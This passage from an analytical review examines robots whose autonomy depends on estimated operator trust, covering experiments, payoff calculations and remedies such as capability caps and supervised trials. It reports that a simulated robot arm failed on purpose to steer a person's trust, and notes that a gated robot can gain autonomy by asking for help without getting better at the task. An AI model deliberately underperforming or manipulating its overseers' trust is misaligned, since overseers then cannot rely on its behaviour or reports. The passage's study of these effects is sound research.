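An experiment whose data Gao and Lee used to check their model comes closer to testing this. Over three days, 24 people ran a simulated orange-juice pasteuriser for 38 four-minute trials, choosing between automatic and manual control. Faults sometimes affected one of these modes and grew larger over successive trials. Half the conditions included a continuous sound that let operators hear the state of the plant, and the others included only meaningless noise.

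Trust was better calibrated with the meaningful sound than with the noise, and it adjusted more readily when the automation failed. To match the data, Gao and Lee had the simulated operator's belief close half the gap to the automation's true capability at each step with the sound, but only a tenth with the noise. If a robot's capability fell from 0.95 to 0.50, a belief that closed half the gap at each step would drop below 0.75 after one step, while one that closed a tenth would take six. In both cases, trust would lag slightly behind belief.

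Those two speeds are rough estimates. In one of the sound conditions, the model explained 79 per cent of the variation in people's reliance with the chosen speed, and 80 per cent when it assumed that beliefs followed the automation perfectly. Gao and Lee ruled out the perfect version because the plant's display was not perfectly clear. The experiment gives good reason to think that clearer feedback speeds up correction, but it does not show exactly by how much.

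More participants switched to manual control as faults in the automation grew. When Gao and Lee made their simulated operators so reluctant to switch that the first choice became permanent, the model explained only 4 per cent of the variation, so permanent lock-in poorly describes how these participants behaved without a gate. They nearly always used one mode throughout a trial, but each new trial started in automatic mode, which let them observe the automation again. A trust gate that kept the automation off from one trial to the next would have removed that opportunity.

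In the complacency experiment, people whose automation alternated between good and poor performance remained better at noticing its failures than those whose automation stayed the same. A robot whose performance visibly varies may therefore keep its operator alert, and gating on trust could also improve most on a fixed rule with such robots. Lasting overtrust is a greater risk when a robot performs steadily and its failures are hard to notice.

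### Conditions for correction and lock-in

For overtrust to correct itself, the operator must notice enough failures to bring trust below the threshold. In the lock-in model with a threshold of 0.75, this means noticing failures in more than a quarter of all tasks while trust is at the threshold. If the robot fails half the time, the operator must notice more than half its failures. At c = 0.7 the operator must notice more than 83 per cent of them, and at c = 0.74 more than 96 per cent. Robots just below the break-even point are therefore the hardest to catch, although they do the least harm. Overtrust becomes harmful and lasting when a robot with serious faults fails silently, the operator has other work to do, and nobody checks the results later.

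Distrust needs a different remedy, because closer attention doesn't help when there is nothing to watch. The operator must keep receiving evidence about the robot after losing trust in it, which a threshold gate can allow if it controls only some of the robot's tasks. For instance, the shelf-picking robot always acted alone on easy objects, so an operator who distrusted it on hard ones still saw it work. An operator with one opinion of the whole robot may regain enough trust from these successes to let it try hard objects again. An operator who judges each function separately would not make the mistake of generalizing from easy objects to hard ones, but would also have no new reason to trust the robot with the hard ones. This functional specificity usually improves a gate's decisions, but in this case it can prolong the distrust.

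Trust errors are most likely to lock in when a threshold gate covers everything the robot does, the operator can't see the robot's abilities while it is idle, and nobody else tells the operator about them. Under those conditions, a good robot can lose its autonomy after a poor first impression or one unlucky failure, and nothing in the loop will restore it.

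## What have experiments with trust-dependent autonomy found?

Several research groups have tested robots that adjust to an estimate of their operator's trust. Most of these robots outperformed the alternatives, mainly by avoiding interruptions or changing the operator's trust. Few of the experiments let a gate control the robot's autonomy while the operator's trust was miscalibrated, so they provide less evidence about the argument against gating than their results might suggest.

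### A gate that predicts interruptions

The shelf-picking robot's threshold of 0.73 came from an experiment in which the robot asked for help at random. Mangalindan and colleagues then tested the gate on new participants and analysed the results of 18. Each person supervised the simulated robot through two blocks of 40 objects, half of them easy and half hard. The robot used the gate in one block, and in the other it ignored trust and never asked for help. The median score was 84 points with the gate and 69 without it. A difference that large would be very unlikely if the two policies were equally good (p = 0.0007).

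Without a trust estimate, the best rule was never to ask, though only by a small margin. People in the first experiment had interrupted about 18 per cent of the robot's attempts at hard objects, so an attempt was worth 1.02 points on average, compared with 1 point for asking. The gate could improve on this by asking only when an interruption was likely. The robot's success rate on hard objects was known and fixed at 75 per cent, so the trust estimate only had to predict interruptions.

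The paper's own estimates explain only a small part of the 15-point advantage. By those estimates, trying a hard object is worth 1.18 points when the operator's trust is high, compared with 1.02 for the baseline, a difference of about 3 points over 20 hard objects. Chance probably contributed, because turning one success into a failure changes a block's score by 7 points. Even a robot that tried every object without interruption would average about 81 points, which is below the gate's median.

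The new participants may also have interrupted the baseline robot more often than people in the first experiment. An average of 69 points would mean they interrupted nearly half of its attempts at hard objects. The result is good evidence that the gate helped, but not a reliable estimate of how much it would help elsewhere.

Participants also trusted the robot more after working with the gate. Their average score on a 14-item trust questionnaire was 44 before the experiment, 44.9 after the block without the gate and 50.7 after the block with it. The robot was equally capable in both blocks. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that asking for help makes a robot look careful, which is reasonable to value. But if trust also determines autonomy, a robot can gain autonomy by asking for help without getting better at the task.

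### Recalculating the threshold

The threshold of 0.73 is right only for a robot that succeeds on 75 per cent of hard objects. The following calculation uses the paper's scores and its estimates of how often operators interrupt, but varies the success rate.

An uninterrupted attempt is worth 3c − 4 × (1 − c), or 7c − 4 points. If b is the probability that trust is high, the operator lets the attempt go ahead with probability 0.43 + 0.51 × b. Trying beats asking when:

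(7c − 4) × (0.43 + 0.51 × b) > 1

| Capability on hard objects | When the robot should act alone |
|---|---|
| 0.72 or lower | never |
| 0.75 | if b is above 0.73 |
| 0.80 | if b is above 0.38 |
| 0.85 | if b is above 0.16 |
| 0.91 or higher | always |

Trust affects the best choice only when the robot's capability is between about 0.72 and 0.90. Below that range the robot should ask even if the operator trusts it completely, and above it the robot should try even if the operator is likely to interrupt.

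The threshold is also very sensitive to capability. A designer would need about 800 attempts to measure a success rate near 75 per cent to within 3 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. Small errors do little harm, though. A robot that wrongly tries a hard object with a fully trusting operator loses only about 0.02 points at c = 0.72, compared with nearly 1.5 at c = 0.50.

These figures assume that operators interrupt at the same rate whatever the robot's capability, and that they cannot tell which attempts are about to fail. If they could tell, they would save 4 points by stopping a bad attempt, so some interruptions would help.

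### One failure and four requests

The gate's behaviour also depends on how the software updates its trust estimate. For hard objects, Mangalindan and colleagues estimated these probabilities:

| Event | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeds | 1 | 0.64 |
| The robot fails, or the operator interrupts | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| The robot asks for help | 1 | 0.13 |

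The estimated probability that a new operator's trust is high was 0.82, so the gate starts open. If the robot then fails on a hard object, the estimate becomes:

0.82 × 0.67 + 0.18 × 0.12 = 0.57

The gate shuts, and the robot asks for help with the next hard object. Each request raises the estimate by 13 per cent of its distance from 1. The estimate is 0.72 after three requests and 0.75 after four, so the gate reopens. The operator did the picking in those four tasks, so they gave no evidence of whether the robot could do it. The robot may have asked for help unnecessarily because the failure was bad luck, or something in the gripper may have broken, in which case the robot can now try alone and fail again.

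This is a calculation from the paper's estimates, not an observation, and some of those estimates are very uncertain. The estimated effect of a request is 0.13, with an uncertainty of 0.17. If the true value were 0.30, two requests would reopen the gate. If it were zero, the first failure on a hard object would cause lock-in. The gate would never reopen, because in the model successes on easy objects do nothing to restore low trust. The effect of a failure is better established. Even if both of its probabilities were higher by their full uncertainties, the estimate would fall to 0.68 and the gate would still shut.

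The software counts an interruption as a bad experience, whether or not the robot would have succeeded. A nervous operator who keeps stopping a reliable robot therefore lowers the trust estimate as much as real failures would.

### How would this gate cope with a better or worse robot?

The trust estimate rises after the robot succeeds and falls after it fails, so it partly reflects the robot's performance. The gate therefore responds somewhat to capability, even though capability does not appear in the rule. Repeating the updates over a long series of hard objects shows roughly how much. The figures below assume that the estimate predicts interruptions correctly and that the robot never fails on easy objects.

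| Capability on hard objects | Share the gated robot tries | Points per hard object with the gate | If it always tries | If it always asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | about a third | 0.5 | −0.4 | 1 |
| 0.75 | about half | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | about three-quarters | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1 |

At c = 0.75, the only value tested, the three policies perform almost equally well. The gate is more useful when capability is uncertain. If the robot were equally likely to have c = 0.50 or c = 0.95, the gate would earn about 1.3 points per hard object, compared with about 1 for either fixed rule. A rule based on the robot's actual capability would earn about 1.7.

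The gate did better here than the argument against it implies, but that result depends on two features of this system. The software revises its estimate after every outcome, without waiting for the operator's opinion to change. Requests for help gradually reopen the gate, which gives the robot another chance to show what it can do. The second feature is a drawback when the robot has stopped working altogether, because with c = 0 it would still try nearly one hard object in five.

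The experiments cannot confirm these figures, because the researchers never varied the success rate within a type of object. Serious distrust was also rare, so the estimates for low trust rest on limited data. In the first experiment, no participant rated their trust below 3 on a scale from 0 to 10.

### Supervisors with something else to do

*Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) reports a related experiment in which 11 people supervised the shelf-picking robot while also keeping a computer cursor inside a moving ball. They interrupted the robot about half as often as people who had no second task. Mangalindan and Srivastava then fitted a model in which the operator's willingness to leave a hard object to the robot depends on trust and on engagement in the tracking task, both scored roughly from 0 to 10.

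Engagement had a larger effect than trust. With trust at 7, raising engagement from 5 to 8 increases the chance that the operator leaves the robot alone from 67 to 87 per cent. With engagement at 8, raising trust from 4 to 7 increases that chance only from 79 to 87 per cent.

Under the resulting policy, the robot asks for help with hard objects whenever engagement is low. When engagement is higher, the robot acts alone if trust is above a threshold, which falls as the operator becomes more absorbed in the tracking task. This makes sense if the goal is to avoid interruptions, since a busy operator is unlikely to interrupt. But a busy operator is also less likely to notice that the robot has started to fail, so the design would be risky if the robot's capability could drop during the mission. That could not happen in this experiment, because the success rates stayed at 75 per cent for hard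 objects and 96 per cent for easy ones.

Five people tested the policy. Their median score was 65.75, compared with 57 when the robot always acted alone, and they interrupted the robot 16 times in total instead of 23. With so few participants, these results are only weak evidence that the idea works.

In the first stage, trust ratings averaged 6.60 after the robot failed but 6.17 after participants chose to interrupt it. People may have interrupted when their trust was already low, or interrupting may have made them think worse of the robot. Either way, a gate that followed these ratings would restrict the robot more after an interruption than after a failure.

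### When operators distrusted robots that knew more

Li and Zhang's simulated rescue task, in which sixteen students each directed two robots, comes closest to testing distrust. Only the robots could detect a gas leak in one of the buildings, and if nobody dealt with it in time, the gas exploded and the mission failed.

Participants first practised with one robot that nearly always kept to its own plan and one that nearly always obeyed, then rated their trust in each. In the baseline condition, those ratings fixed each robot's autonomy for all later missions. In the other condition, software kept updating its estimate of their trust and adjusted autonomy to match. When trust was low or had just fallen, the robots also tried to build it, for example by explaining that they had detected danger in a particular building.

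Teams in the second condition completed almost all their missions without an explosion, a significantly higher success rate than in the baseline. Operators also sent significantly fewer commands. Successful missions took about as long in both conditions. All 16 participants preferred the version that repaired trust, although two wanted to be able to override the robots by hand.

The baseline is essentially a proportional gate that never updates. Li and Zhang found that participants tended to start with low trust, even though the robots had information about the gas that the participants lacked. Under the baseline, this early distrust made a robot more likely to obey an order to leave the leak, which fits the claim that gating autonomy on trust turns distrust into disuse.

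However, the experiment can't show how much each change contributed to the improvement. The better condition combined an updated trust estimate with robots that gave explanations and tried to win trust back. Updating the estimate without trying to repair trust might have left the robots' autonomy low, because nothing would have persuaded the operators to change their minds. Explanations might also have helped robots with fixed autonomy, since an operator who hears about a gas leak may stop giving bad orders.

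A third possibility is that the robots did better because they kept operating with high autonomy, which Li and Zhang give as part of the explanation. If so, robots that always had high autonomy might have done just as well without any trust estimate, but the experiment did not include that condition. The robots also never became unreliable. Raising an operator's trust helps when the robot is right, but if a robot had been wrong about the gas, the same efforts could have produced overtrust, much as a denial kept trust high in the delivery robot that failed a quarter of the time.

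### A robot that manages trust instead of obeying it

People can also distrust a robot that never fails. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) had a robot arm clear a table of three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. A person could let the robot take each object or step in and move it themselves. Inexperienced participants often stopped the robot from taking the glass because they were afraid it would break.

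The team earned 1 point if the robot moved a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. The team lost 4 points for dropping the can and 9 for breaking the glass, but none for dropping a bottle. It earned nothing for an object the person moved.

Chen and colleagues modeled trust as a hidden value from 1 to 7. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, and it affected how likely the person was to step in. Their robot used this model to choose the order of the objects, taking the bottles first, while trust was low, and leaving the glass until last. The comparison robot ignored trust and started with the glass, which was worth the most.

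The trust-aware robot scored significantly higher than the comparison robot in an online experiment with 201 people, who watched videos of the robot, and in a laboratory experiment with 20. In the laboratory, nobody stopped the trust-aware robot from taking the can, and people stopped it from taking the glass 71 per cent less often than the comparison robot. Average trust changed similarly in both groups. The trust-aware robot did better because it attempted the glass after trust had risen.

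Taking trust into account helped here, but this doesn't directly support a trust gate. The robot's level of autonomy never changed, since a person could step in at any time with either robot. Simply starting with the safest object might have achieved most of the improvement without estimating trust. The model that included trust also predicted people's interventions only slightly better than a model that left it out.

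The best-known behaviour of this system is failing on purpose. Chen and colleagues asked what the robot should do if it had a 90 per cent chance of breaking the glass. Letting it try would then be worth, on average:

0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points

High trust is now dangerous, because the person should step in when the robot reaches for the glass. The researchers cut the reward for each bottle to 0.3 points and allowed the robot to fail on purpose. The best policy was to try the can first, to find out how much the person trusted the robot. If the person let it proceed, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would be more likely to step in when it reached for the glass.

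The lower reward makes this strategy much more attractive. Failing with all three bottles gives up 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if it makes the person more than about 12 percentage points more likely to save the glass. With the original reward of 1 point per bottle, the increase would have to be more than 38 percentage points.

The robot did this only in simulations based on the fitted model. In the experiments with people, it always succeeded. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the policy designed to maximize team score averaged −1.36 points, and one designed to maximize trust averaged −1.65. The difference is small, but it shows that more trust can mean worse performance when the robot is likely to fail.

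If the operator trusted the robot too much, a trust gate would let it take the glass, whereas Chen and colleagues' robot tries to lower the trust first. It can do so because it has information about its own chance of failure. Deliberate failure is a crude way to correct trust, though, because it gives the person a more accurate opinion of the robot's ability with the glass by making their opinion of its ability with the bottles less accurate. The arm could not speak, so it could not instead tell the person that it would probably break the glass.

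Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model uses a single value for trust in the whole robot and assumes that the robot's capabilities do not change. They suggest extending the model to include capabilities that change.

### Slowing down when trust falls

A robot can also respond to changes in trust rather than its overall level. In *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, Xu (2016) built vehicles that follow boundaries such as coastlines and roads while a supervisor watches and occasionally corrects the steering. Software estimated trust every three seconds from the supervisor's corrections, button presses, and signs that the vehicle had lost sight of the boundary. When the estimate dropped sharply within about 15 seconds, the vehicle slowed down and steered more smoothly until trust had recovered enough.

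This design avoids one problem with a threshold gate. It responds only to changes in trust, so an operator who always trusts the vehicle slightly too much or too little has no effect on it. It still relies on the operator to notice when something goes wrong, although signals from the vehicle provide some independent warning.

Xu compared a mildly cautious version, a strongly cautious version and one that did not respond to trust. Forty-six people supervised all three on a simulated drone. The averages mostly favoured the cautious versions, but the size of the difference was not significant on any single measure. When Xu ranked the versions for each person by trust and perceived cooperation combined, the mildly cautious one was clearly ahead (p = 0.003). Its lead in a combined ranking of task coverage and workload was less certain (p = 0.06). Participants trusted the strongly cautious version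 least, and some complained that it was slow.

Twelve of these people then supervised a real electric vehicle on a one-kilometre gravel course. They again tended to prefer the mildly cautious version over the one that ignored trust, but neither combined ranking showed a significant difference. Corrections were about equally frequent with both versions.

The vehicles' performance varied in these experiments because some boundaries were much harder to follow than others and all the versions learned from the supervisor's corrections. But participants had practised beforehand, partly on a confusing forest route where the vehicle kept veering off, so that they would know what to expect. This is good preparation for a real mission, but it also removed much of the mistaken trust that would have tested the design harder.

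### Systems that use "trust" to mean something else

Some of the evidence for trust-based autonomy concerns objective trust, or trustworthiness, rather than the operator's subjective trust. Saeidi and Wang's scheme, for example, calculates trust from measured performance. Wang (2018) draws this distinction in *Trust-Based Control, Decision-Making, and Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration Systems*.

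Saeidi and Wang also consider that people's own way of dividing control may need correcting. They designed an algorithm that gradually guides the operator towards a better pattern, and demonstrated it in simulations.

*Reconciling Conflicting Intents* (2024) presents a method that calculates the person's trust in the robot and the robot's trust in the person, and uses both to adjust the degree of automation continuously. Twenty people tried it on a navigation task. Compared with switching between two control modes, the method reduced workload by 14.3 per cent and improved usability ratings by 9.9 per cent. But it also avoids abrupt switches, so a system that adjusted automation smoothly without using trust might have been just as pleasant to use.

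### Did anyone test a gate on mistaken trust?

An experiment can test the argument against the gate only if it includes operators whose trust is miscalibrated or a robot whose capability changes while the gate is running. The main experiments differ a good deal on both counts.

| Study | What the trust estimate controlled | Trust at the start | Did capability change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mangalindan and colleagues | whether the robot tried or asked | mostly high | no, fixed for each type of object |
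| Mangalindan and Srivastava | whether the robot tried or asked | not deliberately wrong | no, fixed for each type of object |
| Li and Zhang | how often robots overrode orders | often too low | no |
| Chen and colleagues | the order of the objects | often too low | no, and the robot never failed in front of people |
| Xu | speed and smoothness of steering | adjusted through practice | yes, with the route and with learning |

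People distrusted a capable robot in two of these studies, and in both the successful robot worked to overcome that distrust. Li and Zhang's robots explained themselves, while Chen and colleagues' robot started with objects that people didn't mind it dropping. The evidence is therefore stronger for paying attention to distrust than for using it to determine what the robot may do.

Overtrust is almost absent from these experiments. The only clear case is the robot that would probably break the wine glass, and that was a simulation. None of the experiments gave people a robot they trusted too much and then used a gate to set its autonomy based on that trust, so the argument about overtrust, the more dangerous case, remains largely untested.

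Two experiments measure trust as a result of the robot's design rather than using it to set autonomy. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), people in a driving simulator rate their trust and comfort after encountering an automated car that merges in different ways. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) keeps the robot's autonomy policy fixed and varies only how the robot shows users what it is trying to do. Trust depended on whether the display's information suited the task, not on whether it revealed everything the robot believed. Under a trust gate, the choice of display could therefore affect the robot's autonomy.

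The shelf-picking task would suit a direct test. The researchers could lower the success rate on hard objects from 75 to 50 per cent halfway through a block, without telling the operator. By the calculation above, the gated robot should then earn about 0.9 points more per hard object than one that always tries, but about 0.5 points less than one that always asks. Raising the rate to 95 per cent for another group would test disuse in the same way. A further group could work with a robot whose autonomy depended on its recent success rate, to show whether the operator's trust adds anything useful once the software has a record of the robot's results.

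## Which changes to the rule stop it from amplifying errors?

A designer can limit what trust controls, compare trust with the robot's record, correct the operator's trust, or keep gathering evidence about the robot. Each change prevents some of the misuse, disuse, lag and lock-in that a trust gate can cause. Most also need an estimate of the robot's capability, which raises the question of why trust should set autonomy at all.

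### Capping autonomy

A capability cap lets trust lower the robot's autonomy but never raise it above what the robot's measured capability supports. If ĉ is the software's estimate of capability, a threshold gate with a cap lets the robot act alone only when T̂ and ĉ are both above 0.75. With the running payoffs and a perfect estimate of capability, the results per task are:

| Capability | Trust | Trust gate | Trust gate with cap |
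|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | loses 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | gains 0.8 | gains 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | forgoes 0.8 | forgoes 0.8 |

The cap stops the misuse in the second row but not the disuse in the last. For the operator whose trust opens the gate in 80 per cent of good situations and 40 per cent of poor ones, with the two equally common, the cap raises the team's average from 0.2 to 0.32 points per task. The best possible average is 0.4, and the remaining shortfall of 0.08 is due entirely to disuse.

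A separate cap for each function also limits the harm that results when the operator has a single level of trust in the whole robot. For the robot that drives well but grasps poorly, a cap on grasping would bring the team up to its best possible score. But if the poor grasping pulled the operator's overall trust below the threshold, the gate would also stop the robot from driving, and no cap could undo that.

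Whether a cap shortens the lag depends on how the software calculates ĉ. Suppose it uses the robot's success rate over its last 20 tasks. When capability drops from 0.95 to 0.50, that average takes nine tasks to fall below 0.75, longer than the six tasks the operator's trust took in the delay example. An average over ten tasks needs only five, but it is more likely to overestimate capability by chance. A robot with c = 0.6 has a 17 per cent chance of scoring above 75 per cent over ten tasks, compared with 5 per cent over 20.

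An estimate based on conditions can be much faster. If the designer knows that smoke ruins the robot's navigation, a smoke sensor can trigger the cap before the robot fails. The operator then sees no failures and has no reason to lose trust, so the robot can resume work as soon as the smoke clears. This works only for problems the designer foresaw.

A cap can also cause its own lock-in. If ĉ comes only from the robot's results and the cap takes away the robot's tasks, no new results arrive and ĉ stays low. A robot with c = 0.95 has about a 1 per cent chance of failing three or more times in any given ten tasks, which is enough for a ten-task cap to take away its tasks. This will probably happen at some point in a long mission, so such a cap needs a way to retest the robot.

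### Acting on the gap between trust and capability

A cap does not correct distrust, but software could compare trust with capability and respond when trust is too high or too low. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, September 2026) describes a working testbed for this idea, built around a chatbot rather than a robot. The paper starts from the problem of "misplaced trust causing misassigned power", which is close to the argument against the trust gate.

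The testbed keeps two running estimates on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate of human trust depends mostly on whether the person accepts the chatbot's answers, and partly on their ratings. The estimate of the machine's trustworthiness starts from a benchmark score and changes when an observer records a good or bad event. The software then calculates:

gap = estimated trust − estimated trustworthiness

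The software classes the person as overtrusting if the gap is above a set threshold, and as distrusting if it is below the negative of that threshold. The threshold was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring, because Ding and colleagues wanted the system to react sooner where mistakes were more serious.

Overtrust triggers a warning to check the output carefully, and the design also calls for the chatbot to explain its uncertainty and limits. Distrust triggers a message that the system generally performs well, and the chatbot may also correct a flawed answer.

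Fifteen people used the testbed for 144 steps in total. All 15 sessions began in the distrust state, before anyone had exchanged a word with the chatbot. The chatbot's trustworthiness was 0.925, based on a benchmark score, while participants' trust ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, based on questionnaires. The benchmark measured general ability and had little to do with the participants' tasks, so their apparent distrust may have been reasonable. A robot that urged its operator to rely on it because of a similar gap would create overtrust.

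The thresholds did not work as intended either. The legal tasks had the strictest threshold but triggered a response least often, on 64 per cent of steps compared with 82 per cent for the financial tasks, because the gaps in the legal sessions were smaller.

The warnings had little visible effect. The trust estimate did not change on 21 of the 26 overtrust steps where a warning appeared by itself. Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap in all six cases of overtrust by raising the estimate of the machine's trustworthiness. This was partly a result of the method, because observers recorded a correction as evidence in the machine's favor. The observers also chose when to step in, so Ding and colleagues don't treat these figures as proof of what works. Still, fixing the machine is another way to deal with overtrust.

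A rule that sets a robot's autonomy should check whether trust and capability fall on opposite sides of the gate's threshold, not how large the gap between them is. If an operator's trust is 0.99 when c = 0.90, the gap of 0.09 would trigger a response under any of the three thresholds, although the robot should be acting alone. A gap of only 0.05, with trust at 0.78 and c = 0.73, triggers nothing, although the gate is open and the team is losing points.

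If the software overrules the operator's trust whenever it doesn't match ĉ, it prevents both misuse and disuse, as far as ĉ is accurate. But the robot can then act alone exactly when ĉ is above 0.75, so trust no longer affects autonomy. To keep trust in the rule, the designer has to use the mismatch to change the operator's trust instead of overruling it.

### Correcting trust before changing autonomy

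In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020), Okamura and Yamada tested warnings that appear only when an operator seems to trust a machine too much. Their software compares the machine's reliability with the operator's own success rate at the task, and infers overtrust when the operator keeps choosing the machine despite being better at the task. This is close to checking whether the operator's trust and the machine's reliability fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

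Participants flew a simulated drone along a road to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could inspect the image themselves or leave it to the drone. The drone was right 90 per cent of the time at first, but after six checkpoints a thunderstorm began and the drone's reliability fell to 50 per cent. An on-screen indicator showed its reliability throughout. In some groups, participants received a cue if they chose automatic inspection during the storm and had also chosen it at least once in the previous two checkpoints. The cue was a warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the words "This choice might not be a good idea."

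The researchers analysed 116 people. Another 78 had steered the drone too far off the route to finish. The main results for the storm, from the tenth to the fifteenth checkpoint, were:

| Group | Share inspected by hand before the storm | Share inspected by hand during the storm | Accuracy during the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Written cue | 17% | 63% | 72% |

People without a cue hardly changed their behaviour, despite the thunder, poor visibility and falling indicator. The written cue made a large difference and also significantly improved people's ability to tell potholes from clear road, although the differences in accuracy among the five groups were not statistically significant.

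The experiment shows that a well-timed warning can reduce misuse and shorten the lag after a fault. It is less clear that the warning corrected anyone's trust, because Okamura and Yamada inferred trust from choices instead of asking for ratings. Some people may have obeyed the message without changing their opinion of the drone. The experiment also tested only overtrust, so it can't show whether a similar cue would lead a distrustful operator to use a good robot.

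The warning was also a weaker remedy than a cap would have been. People who inspected the images by hand during the storm were right about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for people given the written cue. A cap that withdrew the automatic inspection might have brought accuracy close to the higher figure. The comparison is rough, because manual inspection took longer and people who were good at it may have chosen it more often. The software already had the information needed to apply a cap.

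Showing the operator more about how the robot reached its conclusion can also correct trust, but it takes up the operator's attention. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) therefore varied the amount of information according to the person's estimated trust and workload.

In their simulation, a person searched 15 buildings per mission for gunmen while a robot recommended light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy. Meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. The robot was right 70 per cent of the time, and half the buildings contained gunmen. At the lowest level of transparency, people saw only the robot's finding and its recommendation. The middle level added a bar showing how much danger the robot had sensed, and the highest also included seven thermal images from inside the building.

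These payoffs make blind trust a mistake. Following a recommendation to wear light armour takes, on average:

0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds

Wearing heavy armour whatever the robot advises takes 7 seconds per building. But in the model that Akash and colleagues fitted to 196 people, the chance of high trust at the start was 87 per cent, and people with high trust followed the robot's advice 98 per cent of the time. Simple distrust would have been an improvement, but telling good advice from bad would be better still. Doing so perfectly would bring the average down to 5 seconds per building, and the thermal images gave people some chance of getting close to that.

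The researchers then tested three adaptive policies on two new groups, of 100 and 97 people. Two policies put more weight on correct decisions than on speed and showed the thermal images when trust was very likely to be high. Always showing the images produced the best decisions but the slowest responses. The adaptive policies fell between the highest and lowest fixed levels on both measures. Adapting to trust let the designer choose a compromise between accuracy and speed but did not beat the fixed levels on both at once.

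Later methods are designed to intervene more selectively. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that constantly monitoring extra information can increase workload. It describes a system that decides whether to show a cue by comparing how likely a person is to rely on the machine with and without it.

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 studies and found none carried out in the field. Most judged success by whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. People can do this while trusting both too much, in which case a threshold gate would open for both. These studies therefore provide little evidence on whether a correction would bring trust to the right side of a gate's threshold.

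A correction helps a trust gate only if it brings the operator's trust closer to the robot's capability. Robots can also change an operator's trust by apologising, denying their mistakes or failing on purpose, but these don't give the operator accurate evidence about the task.

### Keeping the evidence coming

Okamura and Yamada recognise the dilemma behind lock-in, which is that people won't get new evidence until they change what they do. A designer can force that change by occasionally moving a task from the robot to the operator, or vice versa.

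Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tried handing a task back to the operator. Participants did much the same simulated flight task as in the complacency experiment, for three 30-minute sessions, with automation monitoring the engines. In one group, everyone took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people who had been missing too many failures took over. For the remaining participants, engine monitoring stayed automated throughout.

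All the groups were poor at detecting failures during the first 40 minutes with the automation. The two groups that then did the task manually for ten minutes detected significantly more failures afterward than before. Those ten minutes were about a ninth of the total time, which seems a small share to spend on better monitoring.

In the lock-in model, better monitoring means a lower m, which sets how strongly trust reduces the operator's checking. Suppose a period of manual work lowered m from 0.8 to 0.4. For a robot that fails half the time, trust would settle at 0.63 instead of 0.83, and the gate would shut. For a robot with c = 0.7, trust would still settle at about 0.80, so the gate would stay open. Manual periods could therefore end the worst cases of lasting overtrust but would miss robots that are only slightly too unreliable. These values of m are invented, and the experiment measured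 monitoring in a system whose autonomy did not depend on trust.

Giving manual work only to inattentive operators would save time, but the software must be able to detect when an operator misses a failure. That is easy in a simulator, where researchers plan the failures. In the field, a designer might have to stage harmless test faults.

Manual periods don't help when the operator already distrusts the robot, because they only take away more of its work. Such a robot needs supervised trials, in which it attempts a few tasks while the operator watches closely and can stop it. Suppose a robot has c = 0.95 and its operator trusts it at 0.6. If each result the operator sees moves trust a twentieth of the way towards c, as in the earlier example, trust passes 0.75 after 11 trials.

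If these trials come once every ten tasks, the robot would need about 110 tasks to regain its autonomy, which may be longer than the mission. Running all 11 in a row would settle the matter quickly. To account for the operator's effort, suppose that close watching prevents all damage from failures but uses attention worth 1 point per trial. The 11 trials then produce a net loss of about 0.55 points if the robot is good, which it more than recovers in the first task it does alone afterwards. If the robot is poor, with c = 0.6, the net loss is 4.4 points and the gate stays shut. If good and poor robots are equally likely, it takes about seven more tasks, on average, to recover the loss.

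A nervous operator could make the trials much less informative by stopping the robot before it finishes. In the shelf-picking experiment, operators with low trust let only 43 per cent of attempts at hard objects go ahead. At that rate, it would take about 26 attempts to see 11 results. The trials also have to cover the work the operator distrusts.

When a failure would be too dangerous to risk even under supervision, the robot could display what it would have done while the operator does the job. For instance, an operator steering with the joypad might see the robot's planned route on the map. The operator could then judge the planner continuously even while it isn't in control, as with the radar in Gao and Lee's comparison. This would let the operator spot a bad route, but not a gripper that drops things.

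Supervised trials reduce disuse and keep distrust from becoming permanent. They shorten the lag after a repair only if the next trial comes soon. Their results can also update ĉ, which would otherwise get no new data once the cap stops the robot from acting autonomously.

### Why not set autonomy by capability alone?

A cap, the gap rule, and Okamura and Yamada's warnings all need an estimate of capability. One objection is that a designer who has that estimate could use it to set the robot's autonomy and leave trust out. With a perfect estimate, this would also recover the 0.08 points per task lost to disuse in the cap example.

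Some designers also allocate work among people by competence. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026) aim to have the most competent available operator help when a robot fails.

Manual periods on a fixed schedule and supervised trials are partial exceptions, because a designer can plan both without knowing the robot's success rate. Both also produce evidence about what the robot can do.

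Defenders of the gate can reply that the result depends on interruptions as well as the robot's success rate. Trust predicts interruptions, and a rule based on capability alone would miss them. In the shelf-picking calculation, though, interruptions affected the best choice only for robots with c between about 0.72 and 0.90.

Trust may also predict whether the operator will keep watching, but this supports a different rule from the trust gate. Suppose again that operators catch a share of failures equal to 1 − T. With the running payoffs, letting a robot act alone is then worthwhile only when:

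T < c ÷ (3 × (1 − c))

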